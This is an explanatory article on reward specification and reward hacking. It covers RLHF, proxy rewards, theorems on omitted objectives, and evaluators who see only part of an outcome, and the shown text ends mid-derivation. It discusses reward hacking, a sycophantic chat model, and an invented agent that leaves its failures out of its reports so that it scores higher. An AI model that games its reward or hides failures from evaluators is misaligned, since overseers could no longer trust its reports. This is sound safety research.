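# Specifying reward functions that track multiple objectives when humans cannot check every outcome

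## Rewards, objectives and outcomes that people cannot check

Reinforcement learning is a method of training AI systems by trial and score. The system tries something, a reward function gives the result a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever earned high numbers becomes more likely next time. Researchers call the system's rule for choosing what to do its policy. A language model produces text, so its reward function takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ whose answers score highest on average:

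$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

If two answers get the same score, training favours neither, even if the difference matters a great deal to the reader. An objective is something people want from the system's behaviour, such as accuracy, safety or brevity. It affects the result of training only to the extent that it changes the score.

Chess and Atari games come with a score, but ordinary tasks rarely do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear how anyone would write that function. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, though, and the paper's method requires only that people can recognise a good result.

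### Building a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the hand-written reward function with one that a neural network learns from people's choices. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a game, each clip one or two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred. A network called the reward model assigned each clip $\sigma$ a total reward $\hat r(\sigma)$ and predicted the contractor's choice from the two totals:

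$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat r(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat r(\sigma^2)}$$

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the totals. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring clip, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimises $-\log P$ of the choice the person made, summed over all the comparisons. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on $\hat r$. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

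This method was meant to reduce the cost of human feedback. A system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would be too expensive. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The reward model scored the rest. So even in this early form of RLHF, nearly all of the training signal was a prediction of how humans would judge behaviour that no one had checked.

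For language models the recipe has three steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally they train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started:

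$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ differ in how they distribute their answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Developers add the penalty because they do not fully trust $r_\theta$. It was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike them.

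### Why designers use proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in that a designer rewards in place of what people want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain that designers use proxies because they can be easier to measure than the real objective or easier to optimise in training. For example, a company may want its video recommendations to improve viewers' well-being, but its engineers cannot observe well-being, so they reward clicks or viewing time. Clicks are a checkable signal, meaning one that is practical to measure during training.

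The rewards behind current language models are proxies too. A reward model predicts what raters would prefer. Some developers replace the raters with an AI judge, whose blind spots affect its scores. Others reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with the known solution of a mathematics problem. Most training recipes now use this newer method alongside RLHF. The check is objective but narrow, since it confirms the final answer and ignores how the model reached it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these rewards as lossy compression, in which behaviours that people would judge very differently, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can receive the same score.

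Training can exploit gaps between a proxy reward and the intended objective. In a traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, a neural network controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. The objective was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was high average speed. Small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. But the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

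This is reward hacking: raising the reward while doing worse by the objectives that the designer meant it to stand for. Formal definitions differ in what they count as "worse". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look at the proxy itself and call it unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) looks at a particular trained policy and compares it with a baseline. If $J(\pi,R)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, a policy optimised for the proxy is hacking when

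$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R).$$

For traffic, the baseline is typical human driving. The baseline definition is easier to apply because it needs only two policies and a way to measure the true reward afterwards. It is also more permissive, since a policy that beats human drivers passes even if it does worse than it did halfway through training.

### A medical assistant

Suppose a company trains an assistant that answers medical questions from the public. (This case and its numbers are invented.) A 58-year-old man writes that his ankles have swollen since he started a new blood-pressure tablet, and asks whether he should stop taking it. People want the reply to be correct about the drug, to mention other causes of swollen ankles and the signs that call for urgent care, to be relevant to his question, and to be brief enough that he reads to the end. It should also be safe, so it must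 not lead him to stop the drug abruptly without a replacement. Six months later, his blood pressure should be under control and he should still be on a treatment he can tolerate.

| Objective | Who can check it while training runs |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Any reader, at once |
| Brief | A word count, at once |
| Correct | A clinician, or a lay rater with references or other help |
| Complete | A clinician, with more effort, since the fault is something absent |
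| Safe | A clinician for the plain dangers; nobody for the rare ones |
| Good for the patient months later | Nobody |

Correctness and completeness can be checked in principle, but checking them at scale is expensive. If a clinician needs five minutes per answer, a million answers take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of one person's full-time work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes people who make simple mistakes because they lack time or care from people who judge badly even with full information and unlimited time because the example is too hard. More paid hours help with mistakes made in haste, but they help much less with questions on which good clinicians disagree.

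No clinician, however skilled or well paid, can check a patient's health six months ahead, because it has not happened yet when the reward is assigned. Other outcomes may never come to light, such as when a patient stops taking all his tablets and tells no one. Some harms are spread too thinly to show in any single conversation. If an AI assistant suggests antibiotics slightly too readily, each reply may look reasonable to the clinician who reads it, but the harm appears as resistant infections across a whole population. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons why people cannot judge an outcome directly, including highly technical material such as machine code, complexity, and delayed effects such as those of a new gene in an ecosystem.

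### Omission, measurement error and trade-off error

A little notation separates the ways in which the company's reward can go wrong. Let $a_i(y)$ be how well answer $y$ really does on objective $i$, and let $w_i$ be how much people care about that objective. What they want, and what the reward pays for, are then

$$U(y)=\sum_{i} w_i\,a_i(y), \qquad R(y)=\sum_{i\in M} v_i\,\hat a_i(y),$$

where $M$ is the set of objectives that have a term in the reward, $\hat a_i$ is the score that the measurement gives, and $v_i$ is the weight that the reward puts on it. Adding things up like this is a simplification (nobody would trade a fatal error for enough brevity), but it is enough to define the three errors.

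**Omission** means that the reward has no term for an objective people care about, that is, $w_i$ is not zero but $i$ is not in $M$. The company rewards correctness, completeness, relevance, brevity and safety, but not the man's later health. A reply that persuades him to see his doctor and switch drugs therefore earns the same reward as one that gives the same facts in a tone that frightens him into giving up tablets altogether.

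**Measurement error** means that the reward includes the term, but the term's score differs from what happened ($\hat a_i \neq a_i$). For example, a rater without medical training marks a confident, fluent but wrong account of the drug as correct.

**Trade-off error** occurs when every objective is present and measured, but the reward weights them in the wrong proportions, so the ratios among the $v_i$ differ from those among the $w_i$. For example, if the reward gives one point for naming an urgent warning sign but subtracts two for the extra sentence this needs, training will remove the warning, even though every score in the sum is accurate.

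Omitting an objective is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, but it needs a different repair from a trade-off error. A designer can correct a wrong weight by changing a number, whereas adding a missing term requires a signal, and none exists for the patient's later health at training time. RLHF makes the distinction even less clear, because no one writes the terms down. The raters' choices determine which objectives count and how much, so an objective that never affects their choices is missing from the reward even though no one decided to leave it out.

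Pan and colleagues had already sorted faulty rewards in a similar way. Their "misweighting" is trade-off error. In their "ontological" errors, the reward uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as speed in place of commuting time. In their "scope" errors, the reward measures the right thing in too few places, for instance only on highways when the congestion moves to side streets. Both types are mostly measurement error. But the ontological category also includes an omission, in a simulated insulin controller whose reward tracked the patient's health risk and ignored the cost of treatment.

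Real cases seldom involve only one kind of error. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, made it extremely flattering. When a user said he felt he was both a god and a prophet, it encouraged him. Lambert observes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive relative to being accurate. If that happened here, it was a trade-off error, but Lambert describes a general mechanism and does not audit this update. If raters mistook the warm answers for accurate ones, there was also measurement error.

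Better checking directly reduces only measurement error. If the company replaces its lay raters with clinicians, the correctness scores become more accurate, but the reward function still has no term for later health, and its penalty for an extra sentence doesn't change.

### Where "scalable oversight" comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the name "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting good behaviour on the parts of an objective that are impractical to evaluate often. Its example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot's objective is roughly that its owners would be happy with the result after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible or whether the user looks pleased. The robot should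 also throw away stray sweet wrappers and set aside stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) separates the difficulty of checking outcomes from the choice of objective. It attributes harmful side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective function. In scalable oversight, by contrast, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but it is impractical to do so often. These categories overlap, since the paper notes that a signal that is easier to obtain may omit side effects that the full evaluation would have penalised. It suggests a system that sees its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and learns which of the easier signals predict it. The paper is a research agenda that proposes experiments but reports no results.

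Two years later, Leike and colleagues turned the idea into a research programme: learn a reward function from the user's evaluations, then train a policy on it. They assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For tasks that people cannot judge unaided, they proposed using previously trained systems to help them (recursive reward modeling). They set aside whose preferences to use and how to trade them off against each other. Learning a reward from human judgements has since become standard practice, while using AI systems to help people judge outcomes has remained a research topic.

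The term "scalable oversight" has since come to refer less to the cost of supervision and more to whether supervisors are able to judge the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described the worry that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks that systems can do, but not of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also refers to tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. To cover both senses, scalable oversight can be defined as methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably or cheaply evaluate unaided.

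*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that even if people with the right assistance could judge any single action of a very powerful system, having them judge every action during training would still be too expensive. Developers would leave most of the scoring to cheaper AI judges, which are less accurate than the assisted people and typically weaker than the systems they score.

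## What happens when the reward leaves an objective out

Omissions are easiest to find in hand-written rewards, because anyone can read the list of terms. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and lists eight objectives that a driving reward might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time on the road, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people and surroundings outside the car. The measures that regulators and companies used fell well short of this list; miles per collision, for example, covers two of the eight.

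If a reward function rewards progress but has no term for passengers' experience, a self-driving car can learn to accelerate and brake harshly, because a rough ride doesn't lower its score. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. They wrote a reward, watched what the car learned, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This method catches only omissions that cause visible problems during testing. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train for longer on the final reward than on the versions they tested.

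Leaving an objective out of the reward doesn't cause harm by itself. A car whose reward has no term for comfort might still drive just as smoothly. To predict a rougher ride, one needs a reason to expect training to reduce comfort, such as competition between objectives for a limited resource.

### Why training spends what the reward omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this competition. They describe the state of the world by $L$ numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.

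Two things limit which states are possible. Each attribute has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot go, and resources are finite, which the model expresses as a constraint:

$$C(s)\le 0, \qquad s_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The function $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of what is available. People give a robot a reward $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. From an initial state $s^{(0)}$, the robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until its reward reaches or approaches the highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route.

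By their Theorem 1, if the reward rises with each attribute it depends on and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value in that state.

To prove this, suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the reward unchanged, because the reward doesn't depend on it, but lowers $C$, which creates some slack in the constraint. The robot can use that slack to raise a rewarded attribute a little. The new state is possible and earns more reward, so the robot had not reached the maximum. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute.

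This proof does not use the utility function $U$. Theorem 1 therefore shows where the omitted attributes end up, but not whether people are worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome may even be optimal. If people care very little about the omitted attributes, reducing them to increase the rewarded ones may be worthwhile.

### A recommendation system

Their example is a system that chooses what users of a website see. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention and the limited space on the page impose a constraint on the squares:

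$$U = s_A+s_B+s_C+s_D, \qquad s_A^2+s_B^2+s_C^2+s_D^2\le 100.$$

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and every floor is zero. These starting values are invented to fit the constraint. Suppose also that the reward is the sum of revenue and engagement, and that the system raises both equally as it moves along the edge of what is possible.

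| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, utility and the incomplete reward rise together, with utility climbing from 17.6 to its maximum possible value of 20. Utility then falls, slowly at first and steeply at the end, while the reward keeps rising. Over the last half-point or so of reward, utility falls by 3.4 points, more than it had gained earlier. This matters if the final training run is longer than the tests, because a designer who watched only the first half of the run would conclude that the reward was working.

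The shape of the curve comes from what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of the constraint it uses up:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\Big/\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}.$$

In this example the sensitivity of attribute $i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue gains much more utility than it loses. When all four attributes equal 5, the sensitivities are equal and no trade raises utility. Beyond that point the system gives up scarce attributes, which are now more valuable, to get more of the ones it already has in plenty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the result for every pair of rewarded attributes, and utility always ended below its starting value.

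In this example, final utility rises as the designers add attributes to the reward. It is 10 with one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three, and 20 with all four. Omitting attributes cannot be ruinous here because no attribute can fall below zero.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 covers worlds in which attributes can fall much further. Call a problem $u$-costly if true utility falls to $u$ or below whenever the robot drives its reward to the highest attainable value. Now suppose that for every number $u$, the set

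$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

is compact. Then for any target $u$, however low, any reward that omits at least one attribute, and any one of the omitted attributes, there is some level such that if the attribute's floor lies below it, the problem is $u$-costly. The converse also holds: if compactness fails, some incomplete reward and some route avoid the damage.

The condition requires the set of states that are both feasible and acceptable to be compact, which in this kind of space means that the set includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity. Neither the feasible states nor the acceptable ones are bounded on their own, because attributes can fall forever without a state becoming infeasible and rise forever without it becoming unacceptable. Their overlap must be bounded, so anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that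 is either infeasible or unacceptable.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which leaving an objective out of the reward does no harm. The constraint is $x+y\le 5$, people's utility is $x+2y$, and the reward counts only $y$. Each unit of $x$ that the robot gives up allows one more unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much to people. The exchange therefore keeps raising utility however long it continues, even though people also care about $x$.

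The proof of Theorem 2 resembles the earlier one but uses compactness, which guarantees that one state has the highest reward among all states with utility of at least $u$. From that state, lowering an omitted attribute creates slack that can be used to raise a rewarded one. The reward is then higher than in any state with utility of at least $u$, so utility must be below $u$. A robot that maximizes its reward will therefore also push utility below $u$. The floor matters because the omitted attribute can be lowered only if it is still above its floor.

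A second invented example shows how large the loss can be. Keep utility as the sum of four attributes, but change the constraint to

$$e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}\le 40.$$

The balanced state, with each attribute at about 2.3, gives the highest utility, 9.2. If the reward includes only the first two attributes and the others have a floor of $-10$, the rewarded attributes rise to about 3 each, the omitted ones fall to $-10$ each, and utility ends near $-14$. With a floor of $-100$, utility ends near $-194$.

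Pushing the two omitted attributes from $-2$ down to $-10$ raises the robot's reward by only about 0.014 and lowers utility by 16. A more complete reward doesn't help much if the floors are low. If the designers add a third attribute to the reward and leave out only one, utility still ends near $-2$ with a floor of $-10$, and near $-92$ with a floor of $-100$.

### Omissions that do no harm

Leaving an objective out of the reward is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the reward gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Any plan that earns more reward than another cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. At most, it skips a kitchen that the other plan cleans, which loses one point, so the owner is never worse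 off. Skalse and colleagues call this reward unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would rather have those two rooms clean.

With equally valued rooms, then, an omission is harmless if the rooms left out are together worth no more than one rewarded room. This depends on the kitchen having a limited value, which the robot delivers either in full or not at all. In the exponential example above, an omitted attribute can fall so far that no gain in the others makes up for it.

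The reward that was unhackable when the robot followed fixed plans becomes hackable once the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 and the owner's expected benefit is 1.5. If it instead cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans the kitchen, the expected reward rises to 0.6 but the owner's expected benefit falls to 0.6.

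Skalse and colleagues consider a system that can choose from all policies, including those that act at random. They prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and two different linear rankings always disagree about some small change in probabilities. The result also holds if the system can choose only from policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only from those that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

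Language models sample their words from probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so the discouraging half of the theorem fits them more closely. But the definition of hackable is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward counts as hackable if it misorders even one pair of policies, by any amount, including pairs that training would never encounter. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change. Doing so would score badly under the dishwashing reward and very well under the true one, so the reward is formally hackable, but nobody expects the robot to discover this behaviour. A hackable reward can go wrong, and the theorem can't be used to predict how often or how badly.

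### When spending an omitted objective leaves people worse off

Theorem 1 establishes that omitted attributes end at their floors, but it takes a further argument to show that this is bad. Neth finds that compactness is the wrong condition for that argument, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the outcome to be bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is weaker than their description of it. They describe it as showing that optimising any fixed incomplete reward eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, but it establishes this only when the attributes' floors, or minimum values, are low enough, and actual floors may be higher. Neth uses a world with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, in which utility is $x+y$, the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and both floors are zero. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero. Utility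 falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started at $(3,3)$, but rises slightly, from 4, for someone who started at $(2,2)$. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

Compactness is too strong in another respect, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every feasible state counts as acceptable once $u$ is low enough, and the set of feasible states is unbounded. Yet an incomplete reward can still do damage when utility has a lower limit. Neth rescales the utility in the happiness example so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the robot still ends in the same lopsided state, and people still prefer the balanced one.

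He proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every possible state where true utility is highest. Maximising the incomplete reward then cannot produce the best outcome. This conclusion is modest, because an outcome that falls short of the best can still improve on the present.

Actual Balance is the more useful condition. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor in the starting state $s^{(0)}$, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than $s^{(0)}$. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that the robot eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the number of papers it publishes. Publishing many more papers may be worth a slight loss of significance per paper, but no number of papers makes up for losing significance entirely.

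The recommendation system narrowly satisfies Actual Balance. With community well-being at zero, the other three attributes can give a utility of at most 17.3, and the starting state gives 17.6. The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. If revenue and engagement had each started at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, utility would have started at 16. Actual Balance would not hold, because 16 is below the 17.3 possible with zero well-being. The system would still do harm, because this reward also drives diversity to zero, which leaves utility at 14.1.

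Neth's conditions also assume less about a "true utility function". To check Actual Balance, people only need to be able to rank outcomes from better to worse, without measuring how much better one outcome is than another.

Neth distinguishes two losses to help decide whether a missing attribute is worth measuring. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best possible outcome and the one the incomplete reward produces, and actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and that outcome. In the recommendation example, they are about 5.9 and 3.4, respectively. Measuring diversity and well-being, and then optimising for all four attributes, is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than 5.9 in the same units.

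He also objects that a proxy can include every attribute people care about in a simplified form, rather than only a subset of them. If true utility is $\alpha x+\beta y$ and nobody knows the weights, a designer may reward $x+y$. No objective is missing, so Theorem 1 does not apply, and any harm comes from weighting $x$ and $y$ wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that such proxies can also lead to very bad outcomes. They show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

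A proxy may also share no attributes with the true objective and only correlate with it. Theorem 1 extends to this case because its proof doesn't require people to value the rewarded attribute. If people care only about $x$, the robot is rewarded only for $y$, and the two compete for resources, the robot reduces $x$ to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

### When the reward is only part of what drives the system

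All of these results assume that only the reward determines what the system does. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, drop this assumption and get a milder result. They start from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that workers with several tasks move their effort towards the ones their employer can measure.

In Wang and Huang's model an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. People give dimension $i$ the weight $w_i$, but the agent behaves as if its weight were

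$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\[2pt] (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the weight in the reward. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest reflects what people want, to the extent that the agent has already absorbed it. Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

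An omitted dimension loses weight relative to the others, so the agent puts less effort into it than people would like. But if the first bit of effort on that dimension brings a large enough return, the agent never abandons it completely.

The recommendation system fits this model if each attribute equals the square root of the effort spent on it and total effort is 100 units. People weight all four attributes equally, and the reward weights revenue and engagement equally. With $\lambda=0.5$, the omitted attributes settle at 3.2 each and utility is 19.0, up from 17.6 at the start. At $\lambda=0.7$ there is no gain. At $\lambda=0.9$ utility is 15.5, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1, utility approaches 14.1, its value in the original model. Omitting the same attributes can therefore raise or lower utility, depending on how completely the reward governs the system's behaviour.

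Wang and Huang also argue that omissions become more numerous when AI agents use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it correctly), and each pair of tools that interact adds another (whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other). If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and a hundred give at least 5,050. The share of dimensions that evaluation covers falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

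They conclude from this that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but their equations don't support that step. In the model, the agent misallocates effort because some dimensions carry extra weight and others don't. If the evaluation covered nothing, every dimension would have the weight $(1-\lambda)w_i$, which is proportional to the weight people give it, so the agent would divide its effort perfectly. Low coverage is harmful when the few covered dimensions attract a large share of the effort, and counting dimensions doesn't show whether they do. A single check of the finished work may also cover many pairs of tools.

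### Which assumptions real training meets

Nearly every reward, like the medical assistant's, has fewer terms than people have objectives, as the model assumes. The model also assumes that lowering any attribute always makes room for more of any other, but real objectives often support each other. A correct account of a blood-pressure drug tends to be good for the patient's later health, so training for correctness also improves something the reward doesn't measure. Other objectives do compete. A sentence explaining what to do if the next appointment is weeks away may keep the patient on his treatment, but it makes the reply longer, and the reward is higher for shorter replies. The model gives good reason to expect losses when the omitted objectives compete with the rewarded ones, but very little reason to expect them when the objectives support each other.

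Theorem 1 also assumes that the reward keeps rising with each attribute it covers, but some current rewards stop rising. For example, a program that passes all its unit tests gets the maximum reward, so once the system passes reliably, it has no further incentive to sacrifice an omitted objective such as readable code. Readability may still suffer before then, and the reward won't restore it, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to fall to its minimum. In contrast, a learned reward model's score usually has no natural maximum, and some change to the answer would nearly always raise it.

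Actual Balance is plausible for language models. They are trained on human text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already do reasonably well on many things that no reward term covers, such as politeness and readable prose. Reinforcement learning can then make them worse at these things. How much worse depends on the floors. A bad film recommendation does little damage, but bad medical advice can contribute to a death.

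The least realistic assumption is that the robot optimises one fixed reward to the end. In practice, developers stop training after a limited time, penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, and change the reward between versions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also recommend limiting the robot's side effects and updating its reward as the world changes. In the recommendation example, stopping any time before the reward reaches 13.6 leaves people better off than at the start. Neth points out that the theorems describe the long run and do not predict how quickly the decline arrives. Developers therefore cannot use them to decide when to stop a training run.

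More capable systems may come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions, because they can get nearer to the maximum of their reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider most previously reported reward hacking benign and argue that catastrophe requires unusual competence. A humanoid robot with a random policy would just fall over, but a vastly more capable one maximising a badly specified reward could rearrange the world to increase that reward. They prove, under stated conditions, that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed reward for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their theorem covers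 misspecified rewards in general, including those with missing terms, and like the others it gives no figure for how capable a system would have to be.

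## Learning a reward from people who see only part of the outcome

People can care about the right objective and still score an AI system's work wrongly because they saw only part of what happened. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to search the web doesn't see the pages it read but can still rate the answer with a thumbs up or down, and the developer may train on those ratings. This is a form of measurement error, because the rating reflects the user's impression of the outcome, which can differ from the outcome itself.

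In an invented example, one agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks and reports every failure, while another succeeds at 40% and leaves its failures out of its reports. Evaluators read only the reports, and they take a clean report, one that mentions no failure, to mean a 90% chance of success. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, they score a clean report 0.9 and a reported failure 0. The first agent submits a clean report 60% of the time, so its average score is $0.6\times 0.9=0.54$. The second always submits a clean report, so it averages 0.9. Training on these scores therefore favours the second agent, even though it succeeds less often.

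The agents rank in the same order even if the evaluators trust clean reports less. If the evaluators took a clean report to mean only a 50% chance of success, the agent that admits failure would average 0.30 and the other 0.50. But if they knew which agent wrote each report and how that agent behaves, they would take a clean report to mean certain success from the agent that admits failure and a 40% chance from the other. The averages would then be 0.6 and 0.4, the true success rates.

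### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the general case. Let $s$ be the full record of a run, and let $G(s)$ be its true value, the total reward a person would give it if they saw everything. The evaluator sees only an observation $o=O(s)$, such as a log file or a final report. From this they form a belief $B(s\mid o)$, which assigns a probability to each run that might have produced what they saw. They then judge the observation by the average value of those runs:

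$$\hat G(o)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid o)\,G(s).$$

When evaluators compare two observations, they choose by the same formula as in ordinary RLHF, with these believed values in place of the true totals. The training algorithm takes no account of beliefs. It treats each choice as a comparison between the two runs themselves, and so it learns to give every run the value that the evaluator attached to its observation:

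$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\hat G(O(s)).$$

With unlimited comparisons, and if a given run always produces the same observation, RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Reinforcement learning then maximises

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(s)] \quad\text{in place of}\quad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[G(s)].$$

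Training therefore pushes up the return that people believe they are getting. If evaluators saw everything, the policies that maximize this believed return would be the same ones that maximize the actual return. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly which policy was acting could work out its average result in advance, so the two returns would be equal even if that evaluator saw nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The policy changes throughout training, and people who compare two outputs can't know the success rate of the version that produced them.

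Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, has the same problem. It trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, but those people still see only part of the outcome.

The model assumes that evaluators average correctly over everything that might have happened and make only random errors when choosing. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

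### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Evaluators can overrate a run or underrate it. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

Averaging over the runs that a policy produces gives its overestimation error $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and its underestimation error $\bar E^-(\pi)$. The believed return is the true return plus the overestimation minus the underestimation:

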